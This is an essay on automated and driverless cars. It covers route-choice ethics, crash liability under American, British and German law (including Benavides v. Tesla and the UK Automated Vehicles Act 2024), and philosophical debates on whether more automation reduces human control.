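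Tesla's Cybercab is the best-known candidate for a driverless car that people can buy. Elon Musk promised a price below 30,000 dollars when he presented it in 2024, according to The Business Times' *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service*. Tesla has so far used it as a taxi. The company began paid rides with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026, alongside Model Y cars that have ordinary controls and, in some cases, a human backup driver.

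Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable federal standard. Some of those standards were written for cars with a driver. One requires the driver to work the brakes with a foot control, and the Cybercab has no pedals. On the day of the launch, the American regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of about 1,000 cars. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the audit will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), Tesla answered NHTSA's 21 questions by the October deadline but asked the regulator to keep its response confidential, and the public version contains no information.

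NHTSA has not found that the car breaks any standard. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, took the slower route of obtaining an exemption for its own vehicle without a steering wheel. UA.News reports a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year.

If Tesla sells Cybercabs to the public, the owner will take over some of the fleet operator's decisions. She could have the car wait half an hour for a friend without considering the next customer. She would still need somebody to update the map, keep the car off flooded roads and guide it when it needs help, because she cannot do all that alone. The manufacturer would therefore keep some authority over the route.

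### Whose street the car takes

In *Autonomous Navigation*, the philosopher Patrick Lin points out that a self-driving car's choice of route can affect people outside the car. He focuses on everyday navigation rather than the much-discussed dilemmas about whom a car should hit. A self-driving car has to choose its own route, particularly when it is empty, and there is often no single correct one. The faster road may have more junctions and turns, while the longer one may be safer. When the software chooses between them, it makes a decision about risk that the passenger may know nothing about.

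Other people share that risk. Lin points to complaints that Waze sent many cars through quiet neighbourhoods, where they could endanger children playing in the street and lower property values through noise. The residents don't benefit from the time saved and have no say in the decision, so Lin sees a problem for democracy as well as ethics.

Lin concedes that navigation apps already do this, so the dilemma is not unique to driverless cars. The best reply is that a fleet makes the problem easier to solve. One operator can keep its entire fleet off a street by changing the map, whereas thousands of Waze drivers each choose their own route. The fleet's cars may also be less dangerous. If the IIHS ratio of 0.32 held on a residential street, three times as many driverless cars would cause about as many crashes as the present traffic (3 × 0.32 = 0.96).

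That calculation covers crashes but not noise. An operator also cannot protect every street at once, because keeping cars off one street can send them down another. In 2021 the San Francisco television station KPIX reported that Waymo cars, which then had human specialists at the wheel, kept driving into a dead-end section of 15th Avenue and turning round, as often as 50 times a day by one resident's account. Waymo said the cars were avoiding nearby Lake Street because of signs there against through traffic.

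The reply therefore works only if someone other than the operator decides how to distribute the traffic. A city council could limit the number of fleet cars per hour on residential streets and publish the limits so that residents can contest them. Such limits would be hard to enforce against individual drivers. It would make sense to start with empty cars, because keeping them on main roads would not lengthen any passenger's ride. At the rates in the cost table, a two-minute detour would cost the operator between 0.20 and 1 euro for the car's time, plus electricity.

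## Who is responsible at each step

Suppose half of lane C has collapsed into a ditch. The council has closed the lane, but somebody has removed the barrier, and the map still shows the lane as open. After dark, a car on its way to the airport comes round a bend, swerves to avoid the hole and hits a cyclist, breaking the cyclist's leg. Who is responsible depends on who chose the lane and who was driving.

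After the crash, criminal law determines whether the state should punish someone, for example for careless driving. Civil law determines who owes the cyclist compensation. Insurance rules determine who pays her first and who must reimburse the insurer later. A company can therefore owe damages without having committed a crime.

Fernández Llorca suggests that people are fully responsible at SAE Levels 1 and 2, share responsibility at Level 3 and have none for the driving at Levels 4 and 5. This is a reasonable first guess, but it leaves out the route and does not separate the three kinds of responsibility. The table shows how British law would probably treat the crash once the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is fully in force.

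| Arrangement | Who could face prosecution or official sanctions | Who could owe compensation | Who pays the cyclist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory route | The driver, if she drove carelessly | The driver, perhaps the road authority, and less probably the map company | The driver's insurer |
| Binding route from an employer | The driver, and the employer if it knowingly sent her into danger | The employer, for her driving and for its own planning | The employer's insurer |
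| Supervised driving | The driver | The driver, and the manufacturer if the car was defective | The driver's insurer |
| Takeover on request | The company while the system drives; the person once her time to take over has run out | The company or the person, depending on the cause | The car's insurer |
| Driverless ride | The companies behind the car, not the passenger | The companies behind the car | The car's insurer |

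A Level 3 motorway feature should never drive on lane C. In the takeover version, roadworks divert traffic from motorway A onto lane C, and the crash happens around the time of the handover. In the driverless version, the fleet's map wrongly includes lane C.

### A road that the software suggested

A driver who follows a route suggested by an app must still drive slowly enough to stop within the distance she can see, and blaming the app is no defence to careless driving. The map company's liability is less clear.

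In 2010 Lauren Rosenberg sued Google in Utah after she followed its walking directions onto a busy rural highway with no pavement and a car hit her. The court dismissed her claim against Google on ordinary negligence principles and did not decide whether free-speech law protects directions (Balasubramani, 2011, *Injured Pedestrian Can’t Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information*). Google had argued that liability would discourage companies from providing information. Lowering the Bar's *Judge Dismisses Google-Walking-Directions Case* (2011) mentions contrary cases in which makers of aeronautical charts were liable for defects, but those charts are technical documents for a small group of users. Car navigation falls somewhere between walking directions and aeronautical charts, because anyone can use it but a driver at night may rely on it almost as heavily as a pilot relies on a chart.

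Philip Paxson's family had a stronger case on its facts. Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 after driving off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, while following Google Maps home in the dark and rain. Schoenbaum (2023) reports the family's claim that Google knew of the collapse and failed to update its map. The bridge had been down since 2013. A resident reported it through the map's correction tool in September 2020, and Google confirmed by email that November that the report was under review. The family also argued that Google should have known from its own traffic data that nobody was crossing the bridge.

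Google told the Associated Press that it aims to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the suit, according to Schoenbaum. The family also sued the companies and the man it held responsible for the bridge. Barricades normally closed the bridge, but they were missing that night after vandalism, Mahoning Matters reports. These accounts date from when the suit was filed, before any court had examined the claims.

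Unlike Rosenberg, who could see what kind of road she was walking on, Paxson could not see the gap. Google had also allegedly known about this bridge for two years. Both facts weaken the argument that a map company owes its users no duty of care. But the owner of a broken bridge is better placed than a map company to block it, and a company that had to act on every report might remove safe roads from its maps.

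American courts have begun to consider whether an app's maker can share the blame for how somebody drives. *Snapchat settles lawsuit over the app's discontinued speed filter* (Manins, 2026) describes a Georgia couple's lawsuit over a 2015 crash. They alleged that a teenager was trying to reach 100 mph to post the speed on Snapchat. In 2022 Georgia's Supreme Court let the case continue, holding that a maker's duty to design a product with reasonable care can cover foreseeable misuse. Snapchat settled without admitting liability just before a trial due to start on 2 November 2026, so no jury decided whether it shared the blame.

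### A road that the employer required

An employer generally has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work, whatever route they take. It can also be liable for its own negligence if it planned the route badly. If the dispatcher knew about the hole and still required lane C, the cyclist could claim on both grounds.

Two American cases show how lawyers argue about an employer's part in a lorry crash, although neither involved routing software. In December 2022, a lorry carrying a FedEx load killed a man on the icy shoulder of an Oregon motorway. According to Land Line's *Nine days into trial, FedEx settles fatal crash case*, FedEx argued that the road had seemed safe because the authorities had not restricted travel, while the family's lawyers blamed overwork and poor training. The parties settled on secret terms after nine days of trial. In Colorado, a lorry carrying an excavator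 too tall for the road hit a bridge in 2022, and falling concrete killed a woman in a car behind. Her family accused the driver's firm of failing to train him and inspect the load, and a jury awarded 65 million dollars against him and the firm (CBS News' *Northern Colorado jury awards $65M wrongful death verdict after bridge crash*).

The employer's liability does not clear the driver. The employer told the courier to take lane C but did not tell her to take the bend too fast, so a court could convict her of careless driving even though she would never have chosen that road. The court could take the instruction into account in sentencing.

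### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

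McGee settled with the two families. Tesla went to trial and argued that McGee alone was at fault and that the car had no defect. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access motorways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on this road, which ended at the junction. By that argument, a manufacturer that knows its system is unsuited to a road should prevent drivers from using it there.

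In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. CBT News, which covers the car trade, calls it the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. The jury set compensation at about 129 million dollars, of which Tesla's share was 42.6 million. It added 200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

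In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla had objected to the use of Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot at the trial and had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). The company then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber supports Tesla and objects to a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

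Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that means three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million.

The verdict shows that a jury can hold the driver and the manufacturer responsible for the same lapse of attention. But it does not bind other courts, and many similar disputes never reach a jury. Tesla, for example, settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash that led to a federal defect investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

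### The user-in-charge in Britain

Under Britain's 2024 Act, a car's legal status depends on whether one of its features can drive it autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car's motion and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car needs a driver to monitor it, so it fails this test however well it drives, and its driver gets no protection from the Act.

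The government authorises each feature for specified locations and circumstances, which form a legal counterpart to the operational design domain. It also records whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where she could drive while the feature drives. This role roughly matches J3016's fallback-ready user.

A user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. How far this immunity reaches depends on when the crash happens. Suppose the car asks her to take over before the diversion onto lane C:

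- **The car crashes while she still has time to take over.** She is immune, because the car must continue to drive safely and legally during this transition period.
- **The period ends and she has not responded.** Her immunity ends too, unless the crash results from the car's failure to deal safely with her silence, as its authorisation requires.
- **She takes over just before the hole.** She is immune if the crash results from something the car did earlier and her own driving was as good as a careful and competent driver's would have been in the circumstances.

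She keeps other duties throughout. The immunity does not cover her condition or qualifications, so she must be sober and hold a licence. She commits a new offence if she switches the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make the feature work outside its authorised places. She is also responsible for the parking if she leaves the car where it has stopped illegally, and for an unpaid toll even if the software chose motorway A.

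In court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. Most of the evidence will be in the car's records. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share this data, and her defence may depend on how well those rules work.

### The companies behind the car

Every authorised car needs an "authorised self-driving entity", often the manufacturer, which is named in a public register. This company must be of good repute and financially sound, and it has general responsibility for ensuring that the car still passes the test. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, this counts as a traffic infraction under the Act, and the government may restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Other sanctions include fines and orders to put things right, according to the law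 firm Ashfords. Giving false safety information can bring criminal charges if it leads to death or serious injury.

A journey with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator, which is generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the trip. If lane C was outside the authorised locations, investigators would have to find out whether the company's software or the operator's map had put the car there. The passenger only asked to go to the airport and would not have to account for the car being in that lane. But anyone who knowingly sends out an empty car without an authorised feature or a licensed operator can go to prison for up to two years, or for life if the car kills somebody.

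Compensation falls under a separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which confirmed the role of insurers in compensating victims, according to Shoosmiths, another law firm. When a listed automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The cyclist does not have to find the software error before the insurer pays her. However, a person who carelessly let the car drive itself in unsuitable conditions may be unable to claim for their own injuries.

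### Progress by late 2026

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. Since January 2026, the existing offences of tampering with a car and fitting unsuitable parts have also covered software. The first rules for automated taxi and bus services have taken effect, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

The government cannot authorise any car under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The Act requires these principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. In June, roads minister Lightwood (2026) used *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* to invite comments on a draft. The draft contains ten principles, and the consultation closed on 9 September (Bourne, 2026). The government expects the full framework by late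 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

No car was on the 2018 Act's list of automated vehicles in June 2026, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026). For now, the person at the wheel of a private car in Britain is legally an ordinary driver, whatever level of automation the manufacturer claims.

### Germany, California and the United Nations

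Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let a person using a Level 3 feature turn away from the traffic, but she still counts as the driver. She must take over without delay when the system asks, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer be used as intended. Britain's Act contains no general duty to act before a request. A German user who looks up and sees the hole in lane C has to react, whereas a British user-in-charge would keep her immunity until her time to take over ran out.

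German civil law makes the cyclist's claim simpler. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries the car causes even if the keeper is not at fault, and compulsory insurance covers this. The limit for deaths and injuries in one accident is normally 5 million euros, or 10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. Since 2021, driverless cars may also run in areas that the authorities have approved, so the authorities help decide which roads are suitable. The keeper must provide a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the car off remotely or approve a manoeuvre.

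In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo after an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, officers in the state have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice goes to the state's motor vehicle department, which controls the company's permit. Injured people still rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, and the state has no equivalent of Britain's rule that the insurer pays first.

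The United Nations is working on a global regulation for automated driving systems that would cover more than the motorway features in Regulation No. 157. Its expert group agreed a draft in January 2026, and the final vote was scheduled for June. Countries have about six months after the vote to object, so no car could be approved under the regulation before about the start of 2027. Manufacturers would have to present a structured argument that the system is safe, pass tests and report on its performance in traffic. The regulation would set the conditions for approving a car, but each country would still decide who is financially or criminally liable for a crash.

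### Does the blame fall on the nearest person?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person with little control over an automated system can get most of the blame when it fails. She compares this human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

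In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's weak safety management.

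One could blame Vasquez because she had one clear duty, to watch the road, and did not perform it. Blaming a supervisor is fair if she knows what she must do and is able to do it. At Level 2, the duty is clear, and most people can refrain from looking for a phone at 62 mph, so the argument holds against McGee, whom the jury found two thirds responsible.

It works less well against a driver who watches for an hour and reacts one second late, because people are poor at watching for rare events. The manufacturer may also have made the driver's duty less clear by advertising more than the car can do. In such a case, Elish's argument supports moving some of the blame to the company, as the Florida jury did even with a plainly careless driver. The two American cases suggest that her claim describes criminal law better than civil law. A civil jury can divide damages by percentage, but prosecutors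 usually look for one person who broke a rule, most often the person in the driver's seat.

At Level 3, the British Act answers much of Elish's concern, because a user-in-charge who reads while the car drives has done nothing wrong. The user's main risk comes when she takes over. The Act requires a transition period long enough for her to prepare and take control, but drivers can take the wheel long before they steer steadily again. If a court expected her to drive normally the moment she took over, she would be back in Elish's crumple zone. The words "in the circumstances" allow a fairer reading, in which the court judges her by what a careful person could do seconds after putting down a book.

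### When software chose the road and a person drove it

Somebody must decide in advance where an automated car may drive. When a person drives, a company can suggest a lane without anyone having to certify that it is suitable. The law leaves several questions about this case open.

One open question is whether directions are a product, a service or mere information. A new EU directive treats software as a product, so a software maker can owe compensation for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its preamble gives live traffic data for a navigation system as an example of a digital service tied to a product, but it also excludes mere information. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the directive covers a map error such as a missing bridge.

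Courts also have to decide how quickly a map company must act on a warning. Two years seems far too long for a collapsed bridge, but nobody could reasonably expect a correction within two minutes of an anonymous report. A sensible duty would depend on how serious the danger is and how strong the evidence is. For example, the company might temporarily hide a bridge after one credible report and check it before restoring the route.

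A company's liability for its workers' driving usually depends on whether it employs them. A delivery platform may therefore require a self-employed courier to follow a set route and still argue that it isn't liable because she runs her own business. That argument should become weaker the more closely the platform directs and monitors her route.

The cyclist on lane C will probably be compensated in all these cases, because the driver's insurer pays if the driver was careless. It is uncertain whether the insurer can recover any of that money from the company that sent the car there, and whether the cyclist can claim from anyone if the driver did nothing wrong.

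## Whether more automation means less control for the person

A driver who lets the car steer gives up a task, so more automation seems to leave the person with less control over the trip. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, believes this assumption has guided designers for decades. He traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-point scale and finds the same trade-off in the SAE levels.

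The simple view rests on three premises:

1. Control over a trip is a single quantity, so one party can gain it only if another loses it.
2. Whatever control the person loses, the machine gains.
3. Each step from manual driving to the driverless taxi moves more control from the person to the machine.

If all three hold, every step leaves the person with less.

Control that a person loses does not always pass to the machine. The courier who has to take lane C can no longer choose the road, but her employer now chooses it, using software to avoid the toll.

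It is also unclear what "more automation" gives the machine. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, distinguish two everyday meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency (working without outside help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A driverless taxi that took whatever road its passenger named would be highly self-sufficient but hardly self-directed. Engineers can therefore make a car better at driving itself without giving it more control over where it goes.

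Even the order of the steps is open to doubt. Johnson and colleagues point out that a computer that only lists options seems to have less power than one that picks an option, but it may not if it filters the list and the person has no other source. Suppose a driver who is new to the area sees only A and C on the screen (point 3 on the ten-point scale). She may never learn that town road B exists. If the software instead recommends C and keeps A and B in a menu (point 4), she can still find B.

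### Three kinds of autonomy

The premise that control is a single quantity needs a longer answer. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, start from a 2020 report by 14 experts for the European Commission, which made autonomy one of eight ethical principles for automated cars. They find three kinds of autonomy in it:

- deciding how the car drives, for instance when it overtakes and how fast it goes;
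- pursuing a good life through mobility, which includes getting to work, friends and doctors;
- taking part in decisions about transport policy.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa see a reason to share the driving between person and system, because partial automation gives the person more say in how the car drives. A driver who waits behind a cyclist until there is plenty of room is acting on her values, and so is one who squeezes past. If the manufacturer sets the passing distance, its judgement replaces the driver's. They also mention a speed limiter that the driver cannot override in an emergency. Fully automated cars could let users choose some of these settings in advance, but Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that such indirect control is enough.

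Full automation would make it easier for people to pursue a good life, because it would help those who cannot drive and free travel time for those who can. A person who can work in the car may also be able to live further from the office. These benefits are possible only if nobody has to supervise the car.

The case for full automation is clearest for a blind passenger. She cannot supervise a Level 2 car or take over from a Level 3 car, so she can't travel to the airport alone in either. In a Level 4 car she gives up no control over the driving, because she never had any, and she can leave when she likes without asking a friend for a lift.

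How much she gains from a driverless car depends on what she could do before. A taxi with a human driver can take her to the airport, and she can ask the driver to go by town road B. Waymo's riders cannot choose the route to their destination. If the driverless taxi also stops at the corner instead of her door, she may prefer the human driver. The driverless car increases her freedom if it is cheaper, easier to get or more private. Santoni de Sio and Fossa expect a benefit only if companies and governments design, fund and regulate the cars with such passengers in mind.

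The second test case is a commuter who takes lane C to work because he enjoys the bends. For him, driving is part of a good life, so the argument from a good life does not always favour full automation. He would lose little with a Level 2 or Level 3 car, since he can switch the system off on the lane and use it in a motorway jam, but a car without a steering wheel would take away the part of the day he likes.

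Santoni de Sio and Fossa conclude that respect for autonomy supports both partial and full automation, and that the two are hard to reconcile within the SAE levels. The conflict seems smaller than they suggest, because the blind passenger and the commuter do not need the same car. One car could also serve both, since J3016 allows a Level 4 car to have a steering wheel.

The commuter and the blind passenger share the roads, however. If the council paints lines on lane C so that driverless cars can reach the blind passenger's house, the commuter may find his lane full of traffic. Neither can settle this by choosing a car, so both need a say in transport policy. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn against consultations that come too late, and cite the social scientist David Collingridge's example of citizens who could comment on the route of a new road but not on whether they needed one. They also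 doubt that driverless cars will help excluded people if luxury carmakers and technology companies develop them mainly for wealthy, able-bodied customers.

Route choice is hard to place in this scheme. Santoni de Sio and Fossa list it among the decisions about how the car drives, but their account of the good life uses Michon's strategic layer, which also includes the route. It makes more sense to consider route choice separately, because a passenger can still choose the route after giving up all the driving.

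### When the car follows its own route

Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, begins with ordinary navigation software, which can already lead people where they do not want to go. In a fictional case he takes from Nickel and colleagues, a driver's needs change but the software's criteria stay the same. She trusts its recommendation and ends up on a road that disrupts her plans, but she could still have left the route. A car that also drives follows the route itself, and Fossa regards this as the crucial difference.

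He sees three ways in which this can increase a person's autonomy. She can give her attention to something she values more than navigation. She can reach an unfamiliar hospital without worrying about a wrong turn. If she wants to arrive quickly, the software has more information about jams and closures than she does, so it carries out her intention better than she could.

The software can serve a passenger's main aim and still get the details wrong. For example, she may want to avoid roads with cameras to protect her privacy. A company could also send her past shops that have paid for it. Fossa considers letting users set their own criteria for the route and asking for explicit consent to advertising. He finds that settings help only up to a point, because preferences depend on the situation. A passenger may avoid a neighbourhood she considers unsafe but gladly cross it on the way to hospital.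 She might accept a route past the shops on most days, but not when she is late for work.

He therefore expects the routes automated cars choose to keep conflicting with their users' wishes. This seems too pessimistic, because he compares a driver who can change her mind at any moment with a passenger who can only choose settings. A passenger who could name a different road during the trip would regain much of the driver's freedom.

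Researchers also disagree about how serious an unwanted route is. Rubel and colleagues, whom Fossa cites, see it as a small restriction within a large overall gain in freedom, and do not think that route planning affects significant parts of a person's life. Fossa questions this because people can have important reasons for preferring a road. They differ partly over whether to judge by the average trip or by particular trips. Two extra minutes do not matter much on an average trip, but a passenger whose car will not pass a friend's house may lose the only chance to say goodbye before a long absence.

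Other people's interests can justify limits on a passenger's choice. Central traffic management could reduce congestion and energy use, but it would be less effective if every passenger insisted on a favourite road. But Fossa notes that a central system would bring risks of surveillance and cyberattack. He also assumes that users own their cars, and accepts that shared cars would need a separate discussion. This limits his conclusions considerably, since nearly all driverless cars now belong to fleets.

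### Danaher's three conditions

Fossa draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who proposes three conditions for judging whether an algorithm respects a person's autonomy. The person must be able to choose rational means to her ends, have an adequate range of options, and be free from unwanted coercion and manipulation. According to Fossa, Danaher sees little danger to the first condition but more to the other two, because an algorithm can filter options, offer incentives or make the choice for her. The table applies these conditions to the airport trip.

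| Condition | Advisory route | Binding route | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational choice of means | Usually improves, because the software knows the traffic | The planner chooses the means, usually to serve the employer's ends | Good if the operator's costs match the passenger's aims |
| Adequate range of options | Every open road, though a menu may hide some | One road, or one order of stops | No lane C and no choice between A and B, but new destinations for people who cannot drive |
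| Independence | At risk from hidden defaults and advertising | Limited by penalties, but openly | At risk if the operator hides its reasons |

A binding route clearly leaves the driver the fewest options, but an advisory route can leave her less independent. Suppose a bakery on town road B pays the navigation company for every car that passes, so the software subtracts 3 minutes from B's total. With time valued at 0.30 euro a minute, motorway A counts as 35 minutes, lane C as 30 and town road B as 32 − 3 = 29. The software recommends B, and the driver who follows it arrives two minutes later than she would have by lane C. She was free to take any road, but the bakery's payment influenced her choice without her knowledge.

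The courier's employer restricts her much more, but she knows about it and knows whom to complain to. How independent she is also depends on whether she could afford to leave the job. In a driverless taxi, the passenger may face both problems, because the operator can favour the bakery's road without telling her and she cannot take another road. Most of the objection would disappear if she explicitly consented, for example by accepting the app's offer of a lower fare for passing the bakery.

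### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman rejects the trade-off between automation and control. He draws a diagram with human control on one axis and computer automation on the other, so that a device can be high on both. His examples include a phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can refocus by touching the person's face on the screen.

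Shneiderman also recommends some rules for such designs. Users should be able to see what the machine is doing, change their minds in small, reversible steps, and get confirmation of each action. A driverless taxi to the airport could follow these rules as follows:

1. Before departure, the screen shows motorway A with 25 minutes and 3 euros, and town road B with 32 minutes and no toll. It explains that the car cannot use lane C because the lane has no painted lines.
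2. The passenger chooses the motorway, and the car confirms her choice on the screen and aloud, so that a blind passenger can use the same system.
3. During the trip, the screen shows what a change would cost. Three minutes after departure, switching to town road B would make the trip 13 minutes longer, because the car has to drive back and the town road is slower.
4. It also marks the motorway junction as the last place to change before the next exit.
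5. If the car has to leave the chosen road, it gives the reason and offers her the remaining options.

The car does all the driving, but the passenger has as much choice of road as someone driving with an advisory route, except that lane C is unavailable. The operator need not lose money by offering this choice. On the invented figures for a fleet's costs, leaving out the passenger's time, the motorway costs 2.80 euros more than the town road on a quiet morning, which the operator could add to the fare. In the rush hour the two roads cost the operator the same.

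This design fails when there is no time to ask. If a child runs out from behind a bus on town road B, a car at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds that a person might need to react, so the car has to brake by itself. Shneiderman accepts this and places airbags and anti-lock brakes in a region of high automation and low human control. At most, the passenger could have chosen a more cautious driving style beforehand.

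Supervised driving fails in a less obvious way. The driver who saw the cones on motorway A had full authority to brake, so her car nominally combined high automation with high human control. But she waited for the car to react, which left her too little time to use that authority. A designer who wants to give people control has to check that they have both the authority to act and enough time to use it.

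Shneiderman's diagram has no units, and he lists objective measures of control and autonomy as a task for future research. His example of a lift shows why such measures are needed. The passenger chooses the floor, while the machine controls the speed, the doors and the order of stops. If that counts as high human control, so does a driverless taxi whose passenger chooses only the destination. It also matters which human has the control. Shneiderman imagines regional centres, similar to air traffic control, that would supervise thousands of cars and change road speeds. They would increase human control over traffic, but not the passenger's control over her trip.

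### Are levels a useful design tool?

If the idea of levels encourages the simple view that more automation means less control, designers might do better without it. The engineer David Kaber opened a debate on this question in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018, defending levels of automation but wanting more detailed descriptions of how people respond to each. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that researchers should consider abandoning the idea.

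Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence concerns whether a change of level has predictable effects on how well people perform, how hard they work and how well they understand the situation, as it should if levels are useful to designers. Onnasch and colleagues had combined 18 experiments on these effects, but Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four used participants other than students. They tabulated those four with their own unpublished experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators, and 12 of the 15 correlations were zero. More automation improved routine performance in one study, worsened it in another and had no relation to it in the other three.

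This is a serious gap in the evidence, but it does not show that levels have no effect. The method ranks results by statistical significance, so a small study that misses a real effect is scored as zero. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the ranking method, and they accept that levels may predict performance in simple work. None of the five studies concerned driving, and driving on a clear motorway may be closer to simple work than running a nuclear control room is, at least until the driver reaches roadworks.

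They also report that several airlines defined levels of cockpit automation for their pilots, then dropped the rigid definitions because pilots combine the autopilot and other functions in ways that don't fit a single order. They add that when a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found levels useful, nobody said yes. The workshop response is weak evidence, but the airlines had tried levels in daily work. Drivers can combine features in a similar way, for example by using adaptive cruise control with or without lane centring.

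Other critics object to classifying systems by how independent the machine is. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, responds to a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military. Shneiderman notes that the report itself called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. In their 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues propose listing what the person and the machine need from each other instead. On the airport trip, the software needs information about the friend, and the driver needs to know why the route has changed. If the software stops prompting the driver before it changes the route, the list shows that the driver loses a chance to direct it and a view of the alternatives. This is more useful to a designer than moving the system up a point on a scale, but the article's case for it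 is conceptual and includes no experiment comparing the two methods.

In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) defends a more limited role for levels. He would use them at the start of a project to identify ways of dividing the work, then turn to other methods, including the one by Johnson and colleagues. He also cites two researchers who want to keep the approach but improve it. Mica Endsley finds levels useful within a broader model, and Christopher Wickens thinks the models need to be simplified in some ways and elaborated in others.

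Jamieson and Skraaning report two further arguments from Kaber, that levels are handy and that the SAE has adopted them. Adoption shows that engineers and regulators find a shared vocabulary useful, but not that the levels can be used to predict anything. Kaber is not satisfied with the SAE scheme. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he would give the person at Level 3 more to do, particularly in navigation and in monitoring the road and the system. That might keep drivers better prepared to take over, but would also remove most of the reason to buy a Level 3 car. In the same debate, Sheridan, who helped create the ten-point scale, doubts that dividing work between people and machines can become a science.

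The critics argue persuasively that the levels are a poor guide for design, since a carmaker cannot predict how well drivers will supervise a feature just from knowing that it is at Level 2. But J3016 is mainly used to state who has to watch the road and who handles failures. Drivers need that information to know, for example, whether they may read while the car drives, and the evidence that the levels predict behavior poorly hardly affects this use.

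### Which kinds of control change

The table compares four arrangements with manual driving on an advisory route. It describes supervised driving and takeover on request in a private car, and driverless taxis as they operate in 2026.

| Kind of control | Binding route | Supervised driving | Takeover on request | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Same | Falls, but the driver can override at once | Falls further, but the user can still take over | Almost disappears, apart from asking the car to stop |
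| Choice of road | Falls | Same | Same, but the feature works only on some roads | Falls |
| Whether, when and where to go | Often falls, because the employer sets the work | Same | Same | Same for people who can drive, rises for many who cannot |
| Use of travel time | Same | Same, because the driver has to watch | Rises | Rises most |

More automation means less control over steering and speed once a machine starts to drive, but no other kind of control in the table falls steadily as automation increases. The table leaves out a person's say in transport policy because that depends on elections and consultations, whatever car she uses.

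The table shows what people are allowed to decide, which can differ from what they are able to do. Bainbridge's argument implies that drivers lose practice when a system does most of the driving. Kaber sees the danger as arising if drivers' skill with harder hazards declines faster than engineers can teach the car to handle them. A driver could then be fully entitled to override the car but less and less able to do it well.

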